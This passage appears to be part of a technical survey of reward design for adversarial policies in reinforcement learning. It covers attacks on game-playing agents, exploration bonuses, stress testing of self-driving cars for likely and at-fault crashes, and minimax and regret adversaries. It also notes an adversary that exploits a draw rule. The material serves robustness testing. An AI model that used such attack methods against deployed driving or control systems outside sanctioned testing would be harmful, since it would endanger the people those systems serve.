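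### Rewarding a change in the victim's actions

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a general-purpose learning algorithm isn't designed to look for an opponent's weaknesses. They added a term to the adversary's training objective that grows as the victim departs from its usual action:

objective = usual objective + *λ* × (change in the victim's action − change in the victim's observation)

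Both changes are relative to recorded play. Subtracting the change in observation rewards the adversary for small movements that have a large effect on the victim. The adversary has no access to the victim's internal workings, so Wu and colleagues trained two neural networks on recorded games, one to predict what the victim will observe next and the other to predict how the victim will respond.

The weight *λ* changes from moment to moment, depending on how much the victim's action depends on the adversary. To estimate this, Wu and colleagues gave their model of the victim only the part of the observation that describes the adversary, scaled by its importance. If the predicted action changes by a distance *I*, the weight is

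*λ* = 1/(1 + *I*)

When the adversary's position alone is enough to reproduce the victim's action, *I* is 0 and the bonus has its full weight. When *I* is 4, the weight is 0.2.

In You Shall Not Pass, this adversary won about 60% of episodes on average, against about 50% for one trained on the outcome reward alone. It reached a 50% win rate after about 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, the win rate rose from about 90% to 100%.

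The bonus helped only with the right weights. Wu and colleagues tried three constant values of *λ*, and the adversary's win rate stayed at about 50%. When they set the weights from randomly generated importance scores, it fell to about 40%. This is plausible because the bonus rewards changes in the victim's action whether or not the victim loses. If a runner swerves but still reaches the finish line, the adversary earns a bonus for a failed attack. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus doesn't cancel out over an episode, so a worse attack can earn a higher total reward.

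These comparisons measure how often the adversary wins and how quickly it learns, so they don't establish whether the stronger adversary used a new kind of attack or a better version of the old one.

### Subtracting the victim's reward

In many games, the players' rewards don't add up to zero. Both players may lose points for a tie, or each may earn points along the way for things that don't hurt the other. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, trained an adversary for such games by maximising

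*V*(adversary) − *V*(victim)

where *V* is the return a player can expect from the present state onwards. In a strictly zero-sum game, this difference is simply 2*V*(adversary), so the best policy stays the same. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage in that case.

Ties show how the objective can change the attack. Suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, and a tie costs both players 1:

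| Result | Adversary's reward | Adversary's reward minus victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary wins | +1 | +2 |
| Tie | −1 | 0 |
| Victim wins | −1 | −2 |

An adversary that maximises only its own reward has no reason to prefer a tie to a loss. If it instead maximises the difference between its own reward and its opponent's, a tie is worth halfway between a loss and a win, so an adversary that can't win should try to tie.

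Guo and colleagues trained two adversaries in a sumo game between four-legged robots, one on its own reward and the other on the difference between its reward and its opponent's. Neither won often. The adversary trained on the difference learned to jump out of the ring, because the rules declared a draw if a player fell out before touching its opponent. It avoided defeat in about 88% of matches. The adversary trained on its own reward stayed still.

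Blinding the victim made almost no difference to the jumping adversary's results, which confirms that the adversary wasn't confusing the victim. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a new reward producing a new kind of attack, since both adversaries faced the same victim under the same rules. However, the attack exposed a loophole in the rules rather than a weakness in the victim. Guo and colleagues also found that attacks that exploit the rules transferred to other victims better than attacks that rely on odd movements.

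The largest gain was in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. The adversary won 98% of games when it maximised the difference and 31% when it maximised its own reward. Guo and colleagues explain that an adversary can earn many of the game's intermediate rewards without harming the victim much.

The blinding test suggests that the kind of attack changed here too. A blinded victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the adversary trained on its own reward, but in only 24% against the one trained on the difference. Most of the stronger adversary's wins therefore didn't depend on the victim seeing it. It may simply have played StarCraft better, although a player that can't see its opponent would also struggle to defend against a good attack.

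In the three humanoid games, changing the objective made the attack stronger, but videos showed the same sort of odd behaviour from both adversaries. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary trained on the difference won 74% of games, and the one trained without it won 52%. Blinding the runner defeated both adversaries almost completely.

### Curiosity about states that matter to the victim

Gong, Yang and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022), kept the objective of Guo and colleagues and added a novelty bonus. It comes from a technique called random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output. For a state *s*, the bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

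bonus = ‖predictor(*φ*(*s*)) − target(*φ*(*s*))‖²

The predictor becomes accurate on states the adversary visits often, so the bonus for those states shrinks, while rarely visited states keep a large bonus. This avoids counting visits, which would be impractical when a state consists of hundreds of joint positions and forces.

In ordinary curiosity, *φ*(*s*) is the raw observation, so the adversary could earn the bonus by waving an arm in a new way. Gong and colleagues wanted to reward states that are new in a way relevant to the victim. They trained another network to estimate the victim's expected return from each state and used the output of one of its inner layers as *φ*(*s*). That output should mainly contain information that helps predict the victim's return.

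They compared the adversary with and without this change. The figures below are win rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Game | No curiosity bonus | Ordinary curiosity | Victim-aware curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66 | 71 | 76 |
| Sumo, ants | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 43 | 44 | 46 |
| Run to Goal, ants | 3 | 10 | 27 |
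| StarCraft II | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The bonus helped most in Run to Goal, where two ants start face to face and the first to reach its finish line wins. More than two thirds of the gain there came from making the bonus victim-aware. In ant sumo, curiosity made no difference, and the adversaries again learned to leave the ring and take a draw.

Gong and colleagues repeated the blinding test with the best adversary from each method. In You Shall Not Pass, a blinded runner avoided defeat in 99 of 100 episodes against the adversary trained without curiosity, but in only 40 of 100 against the one trained with it. Chance variation between episodes is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. But because the test used only one adversary from each method, the gap could be due to either the curiosity bonus or differences between training runs. Snapshots show the adversary trained with curiosity also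 lying on the ground, so it may have been tripping the runner, as the new adversary did in Gleave and colleagues' retraining experiment.

In Run to Goal, the victim avoided defeat in 70% of games when it could see the adversary and 73% when it couldn't. Gong and colleagues conclude from their tests overall that the adversaries win by taking actions that confuse the victim. That explanation doesn't fit this game well, because blinding the victim barely changed how often the adversary won.

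### Four ways to reward exploration

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* compares four exploration bonuses under the name IMAP, short for intrinsically motivated adversarial policy. The adversary maximises

*J* = *J*(outcome) + *τ* × *J*(bonus)

where *τ* sets the weight of the bonus. Two of the bonuses use entropy, the measure of spread from the theory above. Here *d*(*s*) is the share of time the current adversary spends in state *s*, and *ρ*(*s*) is the sum of those shares over all versions of the adversary so far.

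- State coverage, −Σ *d*(*s*) log *d*(*s*), rewards the current adversary for spreading its time evenly over many states.
- Policy coverage, −Σ *ρ*(*s*) log *ρ*(*s*), rewards it for going where earlier versions have rarely been.
- Risk, −Σ *d*(*s*) × (distance from the victim's state to a chosen state), rewards it for drawing the victim towards a state that the designer has picked. The suggested choice is the victim's starting state.
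- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its past policies. A separate network learns to imitate those policies, and the bonus is the KL divergence between the current policy and the imitation.

If earlier versions of the adversary have thoroughly covered the left half of a room, state coverage still rewards the current version for using both halves evenly, while policy coverage rewards it for going to the right half. IMAP estimates how familiar a state is by measuring the distance to one of its nearest neighbours among stored states. A large distance means the adversary has rarely been nearby.

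In most of the IMAP experiments, the victim is a robot working alone, and the adversary distorts the robot's observations, as does the adversary that Sun and colleagues study. The experiments compare IMAP with SA-RL, an earlier method that trains the same type of adversary without an exploration bonus. Both methods used the same outcome reward.

The researchers attacked 22 victims, most of them trained with some defence, in four tasks that reward the victim for running fast and staying upright. They count IMAP as a stronger attack than SA-RL against 15 of the 22. For each victim, they compare the best result from IMAP's four bonuses with a single SA-RL result, so IMAP has four chances to win each comparison.

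The results are more modest when each bonus is considered separately. The policy coverage bonus left the victims with about 12% less reward than SA-RL did in two of the tasks, but only 1% to 2% less in the other two. The risk bonus was worse on average than no bonus in all four tasks.

### Which bonus worked on which task

The differences were larger in nine tasks with a sparse reward, where the victim either reaches a goal or doesn't. The table gives the victim's average reward, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column shows the best result after a correction for distraction, with the bonus that produced it.

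| Task | No attack | No bonus | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 (policy coverage) |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 (risk) |
| Half-cheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 (state coverage) |
| Ant | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 (divergence) |
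| Humanoid standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 (policy coverage) |
| Humanoid | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 (policy coverage) |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 (policy coverage) |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 (risk) |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 (policy coverage) |

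No single bonus was best on every task. Before correction, risk gave the strongest attack on the hopper, the walker and the humanoid. Policy coverage was best on the half-cheetah and the humanoid standing up, and it tied with state coverage on the robot arm. Divergence was best in both mazes. On the ant running in the open, no bonus improved on the plain outcome reward.

On the walker, an adversary trained without a bonus had barely hurt the victim after 5 million training steps, while one trained with the risk bonus had made the victim fail almost completely after half a million. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* explains that hoppers and walkers are unstable, so an adversary that pulls them away from their normal motion can easily make them fall.

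The same bonus did worse than no bonus on six of the nine tasks. On the half-cheetah, the humanoid standing up and the U-shaped maze, the victim performed almost as well as it did without an attack.

### Why the bonus distracts the adversary

A sparse outcome reward arrives once, at the end of an episode, while an exploration bonus can arrive at every step. If an episode lasts 500 steps and the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, a win worth 1 at the end has a discounted value of about 0.007 at the start. A bonus of only 0.01 per step adds up to about 0.99, so an adversary that gave up the bonus to pursue the win would lower its discounted return.

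The risk bonus may also encourage the adversary to let the victim succeed, though the IMAP experiments don't test this. The bonus is negative whenever the victim is away from the chosen state, so a longer episode can bring a larger total penalty. In the running tasks, an episode ends when the victim falls or reaches its goal. An adversary attacking an unstable robot can stop the penalties by making it fall, but if the robot is stable, letting it reach the goal quickly might be easier. That would fit the good results on the hopper and walker and the very poor one on the half-cheetah.

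IMAP's correction reduces the weight of the bonus when the outcome gets worse. The aim is that each new version of the adversary should attack at least as well as the last. The weight is

*τ* = 1/(1 + *λ*)

and after each round of training, the algorithm updates *λ* by

new *λ* = *λ* − *η* × (new attack score − old attack score)

without letting it fall below zero. The step size *η* sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. Training begins with *λ* = 0, which gives the bonus its full weight of 1. If *η* = 5 and the attack score drops by 0.2, *λ* rises to 1 and the weight falls to 0.5. If the score then recovers by 0.1, *λ* falls to 0.5 and the weight rises to about 0.67.

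This rule reacts only to changes in the attack score. If an adversary has never succeeded, its score can't fall, so the bonus keeps its full weight. But a temporary drop in the score can cut exploration short just before it improves the attack.

### What the correction achieved

The clearest test of the correction is to compare the same bonus with and without it. The published table allows this comparison for only one bonus per task, the one that did best with the correction. The correction strengthened the attack on six tasks and made no difference on the robot arm. The largest improvement was in the four-room maze, where adding the correction to the risk bonus lowered the victim's reward from 0.74 to 0.22.

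The correction weakened the attack on the other two tasks. On the walker, IMAP's best attack used the risk bonus and reduced the victim's reward to −0.04, but with the correction added, the victim's reward was 0.80. A temporary setback early in training could explain this, though the experiments don't establish the cause.

A tester could also ask whether the correction beats simply trying all four uncorrected bonuses and keeping the best. It did so on four of the nine tasks. On three of those the improvement was only 0.02, and the U-shaped maze was the only one with a clear gain, from 0.28 to 0.19. (The paper's text gives 0.22 for the corrected result.)

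The IMAP researchers also tested their method on two of the games that Gleave and colleagues used. With policy coverage and the correction, the adversary's win rate rose from 59.64% to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend.

In these games the bonus has two parts, one for unfamiliar states of the adversary and one for unfamiliar states of the victim:

bonus = (1 − *ξ*) × novelty of the adversary's states + *ξ* × novelty of the victim's states

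The method worked well in You Shall Not Pass at *ξ* = 0.5 and *ξ* = 1, but at *ξ* = 0 the win rate fell to about 60%, the same as with no bonus. According to the formula, the bonus at *ξ* = 0 covers only new states the adversary reaches, so the useful part would be the reward for putting the victim into unfamiliar situations. The paper's commentary instead describes the adversary's states as the critical part, which contradicts the formula unless the two terms are mislabelled. The formula agrees better with the results of Gong and colleagues, who also gained more from a bonus that took the victim into account.

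The attacks also looked different. In pictures from You Shall Not Pass, the adversary without a bonus lies collapsed on the ground, while the one with the policy-coverage bonus intercepts the runner and knocks it down. This suggests that the bonus led to ordinary blocking, but the evidence is only a few images, and a blinding test would have been a better check. For the other tasks, IMAP's results measure only how much reward the victim lost, so they don't show whether adversaries trained with different bonuses exploited different weaknesses or the same one with varying success.

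### Comparing win rates across studies

Several of these studies trained an adversary on the plain outcome reward in You Shall Not Pass, yet they got very different results.

| Study | Plain outcome reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% | not tested |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* | 59.64% | 83.91% |

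The spread in the middle column, about 36 percentage points, is larger than any gain from changing the reward. This is partly because Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five training runs, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged over eight. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to the random starting conditions of each run.

The gains within each study are still meaningful, because the researchers trained adversaries on both rewards. But the table can't be used to rank the altered rewards against one another. IMAP's 83.91% is no higher than the best run that Gleave and colleagues got without a bonus. A tester with a fixed budget might do about as well by training several adversaries on the plain reward and keeping the strongest.

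### Rewarding one particular failure

Most of these rewards treat all of the victim's failures alike. But an engineer may want to know whether anything can cause one specific failure, such as a walking robot stepping backwards into someone behind it. An adversary rewarded for lowering the robot's return would probably learn to cause falls, because a fall lowers the return just as well. A targeted attack rewards the adversary only when the victim does what the designer specified.

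In the earlier example, suppose that only the third attack family, which an adversary trained on the plain outcome reward does not use, causes the specified failure. If the adversary is rewarded only for that failure, its best policy is to use only that family, and 100 attempts would produce about ten successes. Training a separate adversary for each target failure could therefore cover several rare failures, but only those the designer thought to list.

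IMAP's risk bonus comes closest to this idea, since it rewards the adversary for drawing the victim towards a state the designer has chosen, although the adversary still earns the outcome reward. Its results show why a failed targeted attack is hard to interpret. In the task where a humanoid stands up, the victim's reward was 0.99 against the adversary trained with the risk bonus, but 0.23 against the one trained with policy coverage. A tester who had tried only the risk bonus might have called the victim robust.

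## Searches for failures in simulated driving

Engineers who test self-driving cars care whether a failure could happen in real driving, while realism didn't matter in the game experiments. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary controls disturbances such as how pedestrians move and how badly the car's sensors misread their positions. It therefore gets the highest reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances.

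### The reward for a likely crash

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 25 miles per hour. The victim was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a simple driving program that follows whatever is ahead at a safe distance. At each step, the adversary chose two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The reward had three cases:

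| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car and a pedestrian collide | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance from the car to the nearest pedestrian |
| Any other step | −log(1 + *M*) |

*M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The average disturbance in this model is zero, so the adversary incurs no penalty when the pedestrian walks at a constant velocity and the sensors are accurate.

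The failure term subtracts 10,000 points when an episode ends without a crash, which makes almost any crash better than none. The likelihood term then ranks the crashes, scoring those with the least unusual disturbances highest. The distance term favors bringing pedestrians near the car, even before the adversary has ever caused a collision. This penalty applies only to episodes that end without a crash, so it can hardly change which attack is best, even though it isn't potential-based shaping.

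The adversary found collisions in all three versions of the crossing that Koren and colleagues tried. The victim ignored pedestrians who hadn't yet stepped into the road, and the adversary exploited this.

The form of the likelihood term affects which crash counts as likely. The probabilities of independent steps multiply, so their logarithms add. An adversary that maximises the sum of log *p*(*a*) will therefore find the most probable sequence of disturbances. But for this bell-curve model, log *p*(*a*) falls in proportion to *M*²/2, not log(1 + *M*). The table compares the penalty for one disturbance of ten standard deviations with the total penalty for ten disturbances of one standard deviation each.

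| Cost of each disturbance | One of size 10 | Ten of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *M*²/2, the bell-curve likelihood | 50 | 5 |
| *M* | 10 | 10 |
| log(1 + *M*) | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The ten small disturbances are far more probable than the single violent one, but the reward with log(1 + *M*) gives a higher score to the violent one. An adversary trained on it could learn to choose a sudden jolt that is nearly impossible under its own pedestrian model.

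### When the adversary learns to behave normally

A reward for likely disturbances can also teach the adversary not to cause crashes. Suppose the most likely crash loses the adversary 40 points, while finding no crash loses it only 10. The adversary then scores best by letting the pedestrians walk normally. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) therefore recommends a very large penalty for finding no crash, so that the adversary prioritizes finding a failure over finding a likely one.

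A large penalty for episodes without a crash makes causing one the best strategy, but the adversary may still not learn to do it. If none of its early episodes ends in a crash, they all receive the same 10,000-point penalty, and without a distance term their rewards differ only by how unusual the disturbances were. Training on those differences makes the pedestrians move more normally, which probably takes the adversary further from causing a crash.

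The distance term in the reward above works against this, because bringing a pedestrian one metre closer by the end of the episode adds 1,000 points, while a hundred steps of one-standard-deviation disturbances subtract only about 69. But the designer has to know in advance what counts as close to failure, which is why *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) drops such terms and restarts the search from earlier states. Distance can also be misleading, since a pedestrian standing beside a parked car is very close to it but in no danger.

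### Twenty-five versions of one crash

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the standard reward tended to produce crashes the car couldn't have avoided, and to produce the same crash repeatedly. They tried a different change to the reward for each problem.

In the test for repetition, two cars drove in single file towards a crossing, with one pedestrian on each side of the road. The first car started 20 metres away at 11.1 metres per second, and the second started 17 metres behind it, going slightly faster. A failure occurred if the first car came within half a metre of a pedestrian, or the second car came within half a metre of the first. Monte Carlo tree search looked for these failures by building a tree of disturbance sequences and searching more on branches that had scored well. It ran for the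 same number of iterations with each reward.

| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward with trajectory dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In the typical failure under the standard reward, the first car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then moved up to the car. The new reward still produced 15 failures caused by pedestrians, but it also produced four in which the first car braked too little and six in which the second car followed too closely. The last two kinds of failure each suggest something an engineer could fix.

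To measure dissimilarity, Corso and colleagues divide each path into *n* segments and replace each segment with the average position of its points. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between matching segments:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*′ᵢ‖

where *c*ᵢ and *c*′ᵢ are the average positions in segment *i* of the two paths. If two paths run side by side 2 metres apart, *D* is 2. A failure no longer earns zero but *γ* times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, where *γ* here is a weight, not a discount factor. Like the novelty bonuses in the games, this rewards the adversary for trying something new, but only if the attempt ends in a failure. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) similarly includes a diversity bonus in its collision reward.

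Averaging can reward the adversary more for repeating a stored failure than for finding a new type. Suppose the search has stored nine failures of type A and one of type B, whose path is 10 metres from the others. An exact copy of B has an average dissimilarity of 9, because it is far from the nine As, while a new type C that is 6 metres from both A and B scores only 6. Using the distance to the nearest stored failure would avoid this, since the copy of B would score zero.

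The measure also compares paths rather than causes, so a car that brakes late in two places may count as two different failures even though the fault in the driving program is the same.

The table is good evidence that the reward affects which failures the tester sees, but it comes from one scenario, and Corso and colleagues report no repeat runs. They also set the search to return at most 25 failures, ranked by reward. The standard search may have found other types and dropped them because they scored lower. If so, the improvement from the new reward came partly from changing which failures the search kept rather than which it found.

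### Does likelihood make a failure more useful?

The argument for the likelihood term is that nobody can eliminate every possible crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) says that engineers therefore need to know which failures are most likely, not just whether a failure can happen. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that finding the most likely failure puts an upper bound on how likely any other failure can be. They warn that the search can settle on a local optimum, in which case the bound doesn't hold.

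Even when the bound holds, it applies to single sequences of events, not to kinds of failure. Suppose the most likely crash sequence has a probability of one in a million, and another kind of failure has 10,000 possible sequences, each with a probability of one in ten million. That kind of failure would occur about once in a thousand runs, far more often than the most likely sequence, but a search for the most likely failure would never report it.

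"Likely" also means likely according to the model of the disturbances. The pedestrians in the 2019 crossing test do not tend to avoid cars, so the reward penalises walking up to a stationary car no more than walking the same path across an empty road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. A better pedestrian model might have made the most common failure in Corso and colleagues' results much less likely.

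Some evidence suggests that other objectives reveal failures that a search for likely collisions would miss. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains an adversary to lower the car's total reward. The adversary's scenarios were less likely and more varied than those of an earlier collision-seeking method. They included cars that stalled at junctions or strayed from their route without hitting anything. By contrast, Corso and colleagues don't report how likely their ten additional failures were, so those failures may not have been rare.

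Likelihood is therefore more useful for ranking failures than for finding different kinds of them. A tester could set a minimum likelihood, search for varied failures above that threshold, and then rank them by likelihood.

### Realism and feasibility

Newer methods often replace the likelihood term with other limits on how the adversary drives. *RCG* (2025) grounded an existing adversary's behaviour in data from real crashes, which changed the kinds of crash it caused. When the original and grounded adversaries both produced a dangerous situation from the same starting scene, the grounded one caused more near-misses and more collisions that the tested car initiated. It also caused more glancing impacts and fewer side-on or in-line ones.

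A designer can also change the kind of failure by reversing the sign of the collision reward. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the adversary loses 1 point for a collision at low intensity and gains 1 point at high intensity. At low intensity, it has to put pressure on the car without touching it.

Other methods, such as *SaFeR* (2026), use a feasibility limit to exclude situations in which no driver could avoid a collision. *ScenePilot* (2026) warns that physical constraints can push an adversary towards the most extreme situations they allow. This is expected if the reward keeps rising as a situation gets more dangerous, because the permitted attack with the highest reward is then at the limit. *ScenePilot* also criticises an earlier method for basing the limit on one particular driving program, which confuses what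 is physically possible with what that program can do.

### Rewarding crashes that are the car's fault

To deal with unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for assigning blame. The rules define a minimum safe distance based on the road users' speeds, their response times, and how hard they can accelerate and brake. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the car must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the episode.

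The choice of response time strongly affects who is at fault. Corso and colleagues set it to zero because the simulated car had no built-in delay. At 11.2 metres per second, their formula then gives a safe distance of about 9.1 metres from a pedestrian crossing the road. With a response time of one second, the safe distance would be about 22.5 metres.

They also replaced the distance term with one based on the fraction of improper steps, to guide the adversary towards bad driving. The printed formula subtracts this fraction, which would discourage bad driving unless the fraction's weight is negative, so the minus sign is probably a mistake.

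This test used one car and one pedestrian, with a neural-network adversary trained on each reward and 1,000 disturbance sequences sampled from each adversary. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the blame reward, it had behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the episode. In a typical example from the standard reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car, whereas in one from the blame reward, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it. The car is at fault under the rules in the second case, but the engineer may need to fix its sensors rather than its driving program.

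*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary to drive on a two-lane highway with the car being tested. The adversary earned 30 points for a valid crash, one in which it had left the tested car enough room to react. For an invalid crash, it lost points according to how far it had broken the safe distance. Given the same budget, it found more valid crashes than another team's adversary, whose reward treated all crashes alike. However, the two adversaries may have differed in ways other than their rewards, and the comparison counted only the crashes that *Dynasto*'s reward favoured.

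Their definition of enough room also favours the adversary. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is only 10 metres, because they assume the tested car reacts in 0.2 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it would be almost 24 metres, and some of the valid crashes might become invalid.

Replaying the adversary's successful actions from different starting positions, lanes and speeds produced 60% to 70% more valid failures under the same reward, so starting conditions can also matter a great deal. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped roughly 200 failures for each driving program by their sequence of events and found only about 12 patterns.

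In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) attack the tested car only through the starting scene. Their system, AdvScene, chooses where to place another car and where that car is heading, but doesn't control how it drives. The reward is 1 for a collision that is the tested car's fault, 0.40 to 0.85 for a near-miss, and 0 for a collision that isn't its fault. Such a collision earns less than simply bringing the cars close together, which can earn up to 0.3.

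Across twelve combinations of driving programs, AdvScene's reward training raised the share of scenarios that ended in a collision from 2.46% to 4.20%, and the share of those collisions that were the tested car's fault from about 15% to almost 25%. A method that simply placed the other car nearby caused collisions in 9.07% of scenarios, but the tested car was at fault in only about 10% of those collisions.

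The tests don't isolate the effect of the fault term, because the researchers removed only the near-miss and proximity terms. Removing the near-miss term reduced the share of scenarios with a near-miss from 10.04% to 7.06%, while the differences in at-fault collisions were within the margin of error. The definition of fault is also crude. The car is at fault if it hits something with its front while moving faster than half a metre per second, which could include hitting a car that had suddenly cut in.

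### Checking blame afterwards

A tester can also assess blame after the search. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed each crash with the adversary's path unchanged while a model of a careful driver controlled the tested car's speed. If the careful driver avoided the crash, they blamed the tested car. By this test, 88.7% of their adversary's crashes were avoidable, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other methods. The 44.8% figure is based on only about 29 crashes.

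Xiao and colleagues describe their objective as taking blame into account, but the reward they print has no term for it. The adversary earns points for approaching the car and colliding with it, and loses points for taking time. Something other than the reward must therefore explain why a large share of the crashes were avoidable, and one of their tests suggests it was the adversary's movement model, which could combine eight patterns of motion. When they cut this to one, the share of crashes that were avoidable fell to 45.2%, and the share of time steps with physically implausible motion rose from 0.04% to 27.4%. An adversary that can move more naturally may cause more avoidable crashes without being rewarded for them.

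The careful driver in the replay can brake but can't steer, so the test misses crashes that a driver could have avoided only by swerving. This may partly explain why the avoidable share fell to 57.5% on roundabouts.

The share of avoidable crashes also depends on which program drives the car under attack. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, shortly beforehand, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. In the same test setup, 39.80% of crashes were avoidable when the simulator's built-in program drove the car, and 84.06% when a learned driving program did.

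## Adversaries trained together with the system they attack

Designers train a victim together with its adversary to make the victim robust, but the adversary that does the most damage may not achieve this. For example, if a driving program is learning from the attacks, a crash that no driver could have avoided takes the place of one it could have learned from.

A victim may do well against the adversary it trained with only because it has learned to counter that adversary's usual attacks, or because the adversary is weak. It therefore helps to assess how damaging the attacks are separately from how well the trained victim withstands attacks that were not used in training.

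### The minimax reward

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to move while an adversary pushed on chosen parts of their bodies, such as the feet. They reasoned that a gap between the simulator and the real world, such as a more slippery floor, acts on a robot like an extra force. A robot that can handle well-aimed pushes should then also handle ice. The adversary's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed, so the victim looks for the policy *μ* that does best against the worst possible adversary *ν*:

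max over *μ* of [ min over *ν* of *R*(*μ*, *ν*) ]

where *R* is the victim's return. This is usually called a minimax objective. Training alternates between the two players. The victim learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed victim, and so on. Each half is the one-agent problem that a frozen opponent creates. The adversary has to keep learning because the victim could otherwise overfit to one set of attacks.

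Pinto and colleagues trained 50 victims per task from different random starting points. On four of the five tasks, these victims earned more reward on average than ordinarily trained ones, even with no adversary present. They also performed better when mass and friction changed. The second result is better evidence of robustness, because the adversary could only apply forces and never changed mass or friction.

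The designer has to choose how much force the adversary can use. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and raising the limit makes the victim train on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the victim from doing its task.

### How the task becomes impossible

Suppose the victim has to cross an empty five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving up, down or sideways, and the adversary places blocks before the victim starts. If the adversary is limited to one block, the task is hardly harder than before, because the shortest route still takes eight moves wherever the block goes. If the limit is two, the adversary can make the task impossible by blocking both squares next to the goal. The victim then earns zero whatever it does, so no change to its policy looks better than any other.

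*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a minimax adversary that builds mazes whose goals can't be reached.

Preparing for the worst case can also make a victim too cautious to attempt a task. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) used a grid where reaching the goal gains 1 point and entering certain squares loses 1 point and ends the episode. The adversary could change where each move led, within a fairly generous limit. The researchers computed the best policy against the strongest such adversary and found that the policy avoided the path to the goal.

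### Rewarding regret

Dennis and colleagues replace the minimax reward with regret, which is the gap between what a capable agent achieves and what the victim achieves in the same environment:

regret = *U*(capable agent) − *U*(victim)

The invented mazes below show the difference. *U* is the chance of reaching the goal.

| Maze | Victim | Capable agent | Minimax reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
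| Open | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| One detour | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Winding | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary blocks the goal, while the regret adversary builds the winding maze, where the victim has the most to learn. Once the victim solves that maze 85% of the time, the regret drops to 0.05 and the adversary has to find another. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes the result as a curriculum that gets more complex as the victim improves.

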